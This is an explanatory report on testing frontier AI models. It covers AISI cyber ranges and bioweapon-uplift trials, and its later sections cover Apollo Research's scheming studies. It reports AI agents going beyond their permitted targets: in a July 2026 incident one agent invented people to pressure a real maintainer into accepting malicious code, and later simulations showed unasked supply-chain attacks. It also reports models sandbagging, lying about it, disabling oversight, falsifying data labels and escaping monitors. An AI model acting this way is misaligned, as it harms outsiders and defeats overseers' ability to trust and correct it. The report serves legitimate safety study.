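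AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with a twelfth cut short by an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, a slightly older OpenAI model, never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to CursDeGuvernare's Romanian report, *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, citing The Guardian, quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying "We expected this range to remain a challenge for much longer."

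Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though no login details. This makes the perfect score less impressive, because the test showed what the models can do once they are inside a network but not that they can get in. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which never finished the simulation, is still informative, assuming it had the same head start.

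### Nineteen actions on the live internet

All of these evaluations measure capability, but one in July 2026 also produced unplanned evidence about behaviour. AISI was comparing two ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, and had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

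AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure a real maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

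By these figures, 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went wrong, compared with 1 of the 35 Sol runs. One in five is not a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's usual rate, however. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and messages it left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI also cannot tell how far the agents believed they were still inside an exercise.

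AISI was partly at fault. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within its intended scope. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet, as OpenAI noted in its own account. The prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had all the information they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch evaluations as they ran. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies", which is a fair description of who was responsible, though the attempts failed.

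AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and is adding live monitoring, and it said it would ask METR for an independent review. The government's December 2025 announcement of the institute's first trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, had stated that no models in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". The episode, about seven months later, meant that this was no longer true.

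### A simulation of the same failure

After the accident, AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would do something similar when asked only to complete a cyber evaluation. The test took place before OpenAI released the model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that this time the institute used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole environment, including any outside targets. A supply-chain attack corrupts software in order to reach the people who rely on it.

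Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, unasked, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

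"Use your best judgement" is an ambiguous answer, and a critic could say that AISI had partly invited the attack. To address this, AISI rewrote the instructions so that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets, which is more worrying than the 29.2% because the new instructions left much less room for misunderstanding.

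AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and acted differently as a result. This could have raised the rate if the model thought its victims were imaginary, or lowered it if the model suspected that its conduct was being tested. AISI concludes only that it is "possible" the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. OpenAI's normal safeguards, which AISI had switched off, are meant to block such attempts.

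### No defenders on the other side

Critics complain that nobody defends The Last Ones. A real company may have staff watching for intruders, but an agent that sets off alarms on the range is not penalised. AISI made the same point when it published the first Mythos result, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

Zero Energy partly addresses the complaint, because it had automated defences, but it still had no security team to notice the attack and respond. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result neither proved that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation nor gave evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in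 AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The complaint is therefore much stronger for a bank with a round-the-clock security team than for a small firm without one.

The July incident offers a little evidence from outside the laboratory, since the agents encountered real people, who stopped them. AISI does not find this very reassuring. It says that in several cases the agents nearly succeeded, and the outcome depended on somebody being alert.

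### Goodwill

AISI can test only what companies agree to give it access to. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed twice as many attacks as the earlier one and finished a range that the earlier one could not. A company could therefore get a milder result without lying, by handing over a slightly older version or handing it over late. Zero Energy has so far produced results only for OpenAI's models, and AISI says only that it expects to test other companies' models in future.

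The government answers that close working relationships with developers have let Britain help fix weaknesses in AI systems before they come into wide use. This argument has some merit, since developers might well give less access to an inspector that could fine them, and few regulators in any industry get to work on a product with its safety features removed. But a company can withdraw voluntary access at any time, and it has most reason to do so when it expects an embarrassing result. AISI has not had to show how it would respond if a company did this.

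AISI can test open-weight models without permission because their developers publish the trained models for anyone to download. Attackers can also download them and strip out the safeguards. In 2026 the institute found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been 6 to 10 months.

### What a security institute leaves out

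Two research bodies concerned with AI's effects on society, the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the AI Now Institute in the United States, have criticised the security remit. They say it leaves out harms such as biased decisions about individuals, the effects of AI on workers, and the military's own use of the technology.

AISI's published work supports much of this criticism, but not all of it. Its blog up to late October 2026 lists no posts about military AI or discrimination by AI systems. It does list a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity, and research on political persuasion, misinformation given to voters and flattery by chatbots, all of which go well beyond hacking and weapons. The objection about labour mostly stands, because measuring productivity doesn't show who loses a job or how employers monitor their staff.

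A body that specialises in security can reasonably leave other subjects, such as auditing benefits algorithms, to others. The criticism is really of the government, which chose to focus its best-funded AI testing on security. It would be much weaker if another public body had comparable money and access to cover the other subjects.

### Findings without consequences

The Zero Energy result came out two weeks after OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on general sale, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI could not have stopped the sale even if it had had the result earlier. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, that the product had stricter protections against dangerous cyber requests, and that customers who wanted wider access had to pass extra checks. This may all be true, but OpenAI itself decided that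 the protections were good enough.

The tests do have effects elsewhere. AISI gave its findings to the prime minister before he said it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control. The NCSC told organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and urged them to fix weaknesses within hours and disconnect anything that does not need the internet. Fakti.bg reports that AISI thinks open-weight models may reach comparable hacking ability in 2027. If so, the main practical value of the test is that it gives organisations some months to act.

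### The American centre

The US centre also relies on voluntary agreements, and the two bodies have often worked together. They jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. In July 2026 they assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found it weaker than that of the leading closed American models.

Their positions have since diverged. The American centre has much less money, and Trump administration officials have told it to stop publishing its assessments, so outsiders can no longer check its methods or see its findings. But it is near the companies, and the US government has far more leverage over them than the British government does, if it wanted to use it. AISI also answers to politicians, and more directly since it moved to the prime minister's office. So far it has published results that embarrassed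 its industry partners and a detailed account of its own mistakes in the July incident.

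## Testing whether AI helps people make biological weapons

AISI can use a cyber range to watch an AI agent carry out a whole attack without harming anyone. No evaluator can safely do the same with a biological weapon, so researchers test harmless parts of the work and infer the rest. They usually measure uplift, or how much the AI helps, by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet.

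The evidence comes in three forms. Question sets test what a model knows, and evaluators can run them quickly on each new model. In planning trials, people write down how they would carry out a task, and experts grade their plans. Laboratory trials, in which people do practical work, are the most realistic and by far the slowest.

### An exam that experts fail

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and a Brazilian university. It covers practical problems that virologists face when laboratory work goes wrong. Each question lists several statements, and the person or AI model answering must pick out all the true ones and no others. A question with ten statements has about a thousand possible answers, so guessing hardly helps.

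On a test released in spring 2025, virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, Chow reported in the TIME article *Why AI models could help prevent—or cause—the next pandemic*. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model at the time, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists.

Until then, companies could take reassurance from biology tests, because a model that knew less than the experts was unlikely to help a would-be attacker much. METR (2026) makes this point in an essay by a co-author of the largest laboratory trial. A score above the experts' removes that reassurance but doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because a novice still has to get the knowledge out of the model and recognise it.

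*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with biology tasks that could also serve harmful purposes. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, and 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds did longer tasks on a computer. Access to several AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison may favour the novices.

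The models often did better alone than when novices used them. AI made no clear difference on one long task, for which both groups received the key scientific paper. Much of AI's help on other tasks may therefore have been in finding the right source, but refusals by some models and a mistake in the instructions make the result of the long task hard to interpret.

### Plans on paper

Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND published one of the first planning trials in 2024. Teams planned a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet, and the experts who marked the plans found no significant difference between the two groups. OpenAI tested GPT-4 that year on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

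More recent results are stronger. In Anthropic's 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, a significant difference, though the judges considered none of the plans fully workable. Better models probably explain much of the change since 2024. Differences in safeguards also explain some of it, because RAND's teams used public versions that refused some requests, while a company can give its participants a version with weaker safeguards.

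Planning trials still assess only written plans. An examiner can miss an error that would make a plan fail in practice, and even a perfect plan does not help someone who cannot carry it out.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Earlier hands-on studies were very short or had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger one, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. It had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

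Over eight weeks, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked through five harmless tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that stood in for the main steps of making a virus. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI, but no laboratory training except in safety. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

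The organisers had expected far more people to succeed. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), who had also expected far more people to succeed.

| Completing the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Panel's forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
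| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people completed the sequence with AI and five without it. AI seemed to help more with individual tasks than with the whole sequence. In one core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and in 21 of them a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

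Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine, so they may have missed some of the help available.

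### What nine successes can prove

A null result, meaning no significant difference, is strong evidence of no effect only if the trial would probably have detected one. This trial had nine successes in total, and two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Doubled odds would mean a success rate of about 12%, or nine to ten people out of 77. The trial would have missed a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI making success anywhere from about four times less likely to about two and a half times more likely.

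After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers decided to combine the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no effect. They put the probability of some positive effect at about 85%, but this analysis deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

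The trial is more informative about very large effects. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems about right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the panel had judged that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold uplift in mid-2025 now looks unlikely, at least for novices working alone.

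### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Sceptics have long said that question sets don't measure tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain only through practical work. The trial gives them considerable support. Its models had outscored virologists on written questions, but people using them did no better at completing the sequence than people with a search engine.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offer a different explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they went back through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with choosing the right materials and method, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting the materials right. By the time they reached the practical work, only 29 of them were using a combination that could have worked,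 and the models had often given wrong advice. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29.

The 41% probably overestimates what everyone could have done with good advice, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Still, the reanalysis shows that lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. This matters for the future because, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, a different group at SecureBio, go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that governments should not treat inexperience as a safeguard. SecureBio's work depends on people taking this risk seriously, but the trial partly supports their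 argument, since more than half of the people without AI managed a task that experts had expected to be very difficult for beginners.

Trials that give chatbots to novices cannot show how much AI helps experts, who may be the more important people to study, or how much risk comes from models trained on biological data. Filippa Lentzos, a security specialist at King's College London, says that AI amplifies the expertise people already have and doesn't remove the need for it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which draws on The Guardian. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work, and some had found ways around its blocks. The cases are hard to interpret because legitimate laboratories run similar experiments. The Stanford biologist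 Drew Endy thinks present chatbots have a relatively limited effect on the risk and worries more about models trained directly on biological data, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr, which relays a New York Times analysis.

### Trials of last year's models

The most practical objection to laboratory trials is that their results come too late. Developers released four new frontier models while this trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. SecureBio had only four days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is too short for an eight-week trial. The null result doesn't show that current AI is harmless, because the trial tested models that nobody would now choose for the job.

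METR proposes running laboratory trials perhaps twice a year, with several models in each, instead of trying to run one for every release. Evaluators could keep using question sets for every new model, and the trial results would show how far to trust them. The cost is not prohibitive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another well-known question set. Finding good staff is harder, since the trial needed four people for more than a year.

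Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Part of the lab's job is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. If the lab takes up METR's idea, companies could be paying for much of the testing of their own products. The Active Site trial had a milder form of this problem. One of its funders, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

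### From a result to a rule

Companies decide what to do about such results under their frontier safety policies. Anthropic describes the first version of its policy, from September 2023, as a set of "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model's knowledge of biology could help people make dangerous weapons, then Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model.

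OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. (It first applied the Critical level in September 2026, to the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra.)

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their safeguards without proof that a model had reached the threshold for them. Anthropic acted in May, when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own planning trials with novices contributed to the decision. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. The stricter safeguards include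 classifiers that block requests and answers related to weapons.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial online summary, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably reached this threshold. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5, with its safeguards removed, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached CB-2.

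In the laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better than those without it, but Mythos Preview is much stronger than any model tested there. Anthropic had no comparable trial of a 2026 model, so it had to base its CB-1 judgement on question sets, planning trials and expert opinion, and it chose the more cautious reading.

### Companies as their own judges

Critics say that the thresholds are vague and that the companies decide for themselves whether their models have reached them. CB-1, for example, depends on whether a model can "significantly help" someone, and two reasonable people could read the same planning trial and disagree about that. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out a different threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

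The company can also change the wording of a threshold. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised CB-2, which had covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now crosses the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Two weeks after the revision, it announced that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. It might have reached the same conclusion under the old wording, but that conclusion would have been much harder to reconcile with its admission that the model significantly helps well-resourced attackers.

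Anthropic had also promised to stop developing more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe, but it dropped this pledge when it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and requires roadmaps with safety goals and regular reports on the risks of all Anthropic's released models. In April, after questions from readers, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Every company already has that freedom, and the original pledge was valuable because it limited Anthropic's freedom when stopping would harm it most.

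The companies can partly defend leaving room for judgement in their thresholds. A precise threshold would have to rest on something evaluators can measure quickly, which in practice means a question set, and the Active Site trial showed that question sets can be bad predictors of what people achieve in a laboratory. Under a rule that left no room for judgement, o3 might have counted as an emergency. The companies also haven't always used their discretion in their own favour. In 2025 both adopted stronger safeguards before anyone could show that they were needed. METR thinks they were right not to wait for proof, because good classifiers take months to build. However, the classifiers sometimes block scientists' legitimate questions.

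The defence is much weaker on who judges a company's testing. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. The lapses were small, but outsiders learned of them only because the company chose to disclose them. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. This is an improvement, though Anthropic still selects the reviewers and can rewrite the policy they check it against.

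### The case against open models

Supporters of open-weight models suspect that talk of bioweapons serves a commercial purpose. A rule that let developers release a capable model only if they could monitor its users would favour companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, and would shut out rivals that publish theirs. If tests find that AI gives only modest help in making these weapons, these supporters say, that cannot justify such a heavy restriction.

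The commercial interest is real, but open models do pose a separate problem. METR's plan for twice-yearly trials assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial turns out badly. METR accepts that this fails for irreversible releases, and a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The start-up Reflection AI tested its open-weight model Beam for biological-weapons risk and found that it refuses 88.9% of harmful requests across several categories, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Those refusals no longer protect the public once somebody retrains a copy of the model to stop refusing.

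How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI puts the gap in hacking at four to seven months. If the gap is similar in biology, open models as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thinks probably crossed CB-1, would have begun to appear by late 2026. We can't tell from the Active Site trial whether such models are dangerous, because every model it tested was at least a year older. That is a good reason to run the next trial on the best open models and to finish it before newer ones come out.

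## Apollo Research's tests for scheming

Apollo Research studies how models tend to behave, and in particular whether they scheme while appearing to comply, whereas cyber ranges and biology exams mainly measure capability. Ordinary tests are bad at catching scheming because a model that behaved well only while someone was watching would pass them all. Its developers would then release it with more confidence than was justified.

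Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that he worries most about AI systems that do AI research (*Can you just train models not to scheme?*). He says the leading companies all have some plan to hand much of their safety work to such systems, and a scheming system could secretly undermine that work. He doesn't think current models scheme in the full sense, because they don't keep coherent goals from one situation to the next. But he argues that researchers should study the behaviour now, while models are capable enough to show signs of it but cannot yet hide it completely.

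Developers can't simply train a model not to scheme and then check that the training worked. If a company penalises scheming, the model may become honest or may get better at hiding it, and the two outcomes look the same from the outside, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025).

### A goal, a conflict and a way out

Apollo typically gives a model a goal, adds something that conflicts with it, and leaves a dishonest way to resolve the conflict. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique of this research, describes a 2024 test in which the model's goal was to advance human progress through mathematics research. Apollo also told the model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model could not pursue its goal unless it was deployed, so it had a reason to get answers wrong on purpose,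 which researchers call sandbagging.

The model scored worse with the warning than without it. The extra text alone might have lowered the score, but the model also wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts) that it needed to underperform. Apollo relies heavily on this kind of evidence because an error and a lie can look identical until someone reads the reasoning behind them.

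In a later test, OpenAI's o3 received a transcript in which it had sandbagged, and had to judge whether it had done so. An honest answer would count against it, and the set-up implied that nobody was reading its chain of thought. In the run Hobbhahn describes, o3 recognised the sandbagging at once, reasoned that it could lie because nobody was monitoring its thoughts, and reported that it had not sandbagged.

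Apollo designed each scenario so that the model's action alone gave a yes-or-no result. But a confused model can take a forbidden action by mistake, so in 2025 about six staff spent several days reading the reasoning in the flagged runs. They counted a run only if the model had written something like "I want to achieve the goal, therefore I will lie". Hobbhahn estimates that counting actions alone would have roughly doubled all the scheming rates.

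### The December 2024 study

The mathematics test comes from a study that Apollo published in December 2024. Its researchers reported that five models, all now obsolete, could scheme: OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In another test, the researchers told models to make public transport more efficient at all costs. The models then came across information suggesting that their developers wanted something different, and sometimes took an unethical step when they had the chance, such as disabling an oversight mechanism.

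Apollo called this in-context scheming because the motive came from the text the model was given. A study of this kind can prove that a behaviour is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how common the behaviour is, since few users tell a model that nothing matters except its goal.

### Training o3 and o4-mini

In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a study of whether training could remove scheming. OpenAI did most of the training and Apollo led the evaluations. Because no current model could carry out a long-term plot, they measured covert actions, which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They found such actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

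The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about a set of written rules before it acts. The rules took up a page at most. They forbade covert actions and strategic deception, and told the model to refuse a task and alert a human if it could not obey them. The training had three stages:

1. The model attempted the training tasks with the rules in view, and the researchers kept only the attempts in which it both acted openly and reasoned from the rules.
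2. They trained the model to imitate those attempts without seeing the rules, so that it had to absorb them.
3. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's actions and ignored its reasoning.

Rewarding good reasoning in the last stage might have taught the model to write whatever the grader would score highly. Hobbhahn concedes that the second stage put some of this pressure on the chain of thought.

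In the main training tasks, the model could not finish the job without secretly breaking a rule, so it was supposed to refuse. Because a model could get full marks on these tasks alone by refusing everything, the researchers mixed in almost identical tasks in which the conflict had an honest solution.

They then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 scenarios, which different researchers had built separately from the training tasks. Covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models, from 13% to 0.4% of runs for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Counting actions alone would have roughly doubled the figures both before and after training, so the proportional reduction does not depend much on how staff read the transcripts. Hobbhahn said that even a 30% improvement on tasks so unlike the training ones would have seemed extraordinary to him as a doctoral student.

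In the failures that remained, the models sometimes ignored the rules and sometimes cited them and lied anyway. Rarely, a model invented a rule that told it to lie. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers also tried two harder cases. In the first, they gave a model a hidden goal of sabotage before the anti-scheming training, which suppressed the goal but did not erase it. In the second, they trained a model further for performance alone after the anti-scheming training, and its deceptive actions increased again. This is a practical problem because companies rarely stop training their models for performance.

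The effect was also much smaller on conversations that OpenAI considers representative of real ChatGPT use, such as those in which the model falsely claims to have improved a user's code. Deception in these conversations fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two results are not directly comparable, but it says it does not fully understand why the reduction was not larger.

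### When a model notices the test

One possible reason is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. Before the training, o3 wrote in about 2% of runs that it was probably facing a test of its honesty or alignment. After the training, both models did so in about 5%. Apollo counted only plain statements of this and left out vaguer remarks, such as that the situation might be a simulation.

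This makes the result harder to interpret, because a model could score 0.4% either by learning not to deceive people or by learning to spot deception tests and be honest in those. In the second case, it might still deceive a user whose request doesn't look like a test.

The researchers edited the models' chains of thought to find out whether awareness of being tested changed behaviour. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about being tested, and fewer when they inserted them.

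Even so, the awareness of being tested that models express in writing cannot explain most of the improvement. If all of the 5% of runs would otherwise have ended in a covert action, awareness would account for only 5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which o3's rate fell. Hobbhahn also thinks it very unlikely that awareness explains the whole fall. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, which weakens this reasoning.

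Ordinary training can raise awareness of being tested far more. In a separate OpenAI model with no safety training, the rate rose from 2% early in a large reinforcement learning run to 20.6% late in the run. If models learn to spot tests as a side effect of becoming more capable, companies cannot avoid the problem by leaving out anti-scheming training.

### Three days with GPT-6 Astra

The problem was much worse a year later. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Apollo had three days to test a near-final version and could read its chain of thought on two of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra wrote about being tested in 41.1% of runs, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

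Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests, but Apollo said this was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time. In one of the six scenarios, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so nobody can tell from these tests how often Sol recognised the same scenario as a test.

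OpenAI nevertheless describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, and has other evidence for this. It replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff with each model, using simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed evaluation awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

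That is good evidence against the suspicion that Astra behaved well only because it was being tested. But the monitor relied on the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's. Astra's count could be lower partly because the monitor missed misconduct that didn't appear in its chain of thought.

The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says, more bluntly, that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. This is a fair account of Apollo's three days of testing, though it leaves out the replayed coding tasks.

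Awareness can also make a model less careful. AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their permitted targets.

### How far to trust the written reasoning

Apollo uses the chain of thought to confirm that a model meant to deceive and to detect when it noticed it was being tested. This is harder than published excerpts suggest. Hobbhahn, whose team could read o3's hidden reasoning for about six months, says the longest transcript was about as long as *Macbeth* and that o3 once stopped to write a poem. The model also used ordinary words in strange ways. "Watchers" often seemed to mean human overseers, according to The Decoder, but the meaning of other words, such as "overshadow", kept shifting. Sometimes the model's actions had little visible connection to the reasoning before them.

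Models' stated reasoning can also omit what influenced their answers. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments by other researchers in which a hint often caused models to change their answers, but their reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases.

This evidence is even weaker for Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals substantially less than earlier models' did, mostly because Astra writes less and sometimes almost nothing. Astra also has far more control over what it writes. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. OpenAI treats this as an early warning, because a model that can control its reasoning might be able to make it misleading.

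According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the findings that Astra could escape its monitors come largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. OpenAI has also seen no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside unrelated text. The online commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls OpenAI's confidence on this point unjustified and suggests that some of Astra's improved behaviour may be a warning sign.

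A written plan to deceive is still strong evidence against a model, but the lack of one is only weak evidence in its favour, and that evidence gets weaker as models write less. OpenAI says that if the decline continues in future models, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking into alternatives, including monitoring a model's internal activity.

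### The comparison with talking apes

Many researchers would doubt Apollo's conclusions even if every chain of thought were complete and legible. Summerfield and colleagues state these doubts most fully in a paper whose 12 authors are all listed under the UK AI Security Institute, which runs behavioural tests itself. They say they want better science because the risk deserves to be taken seriously.

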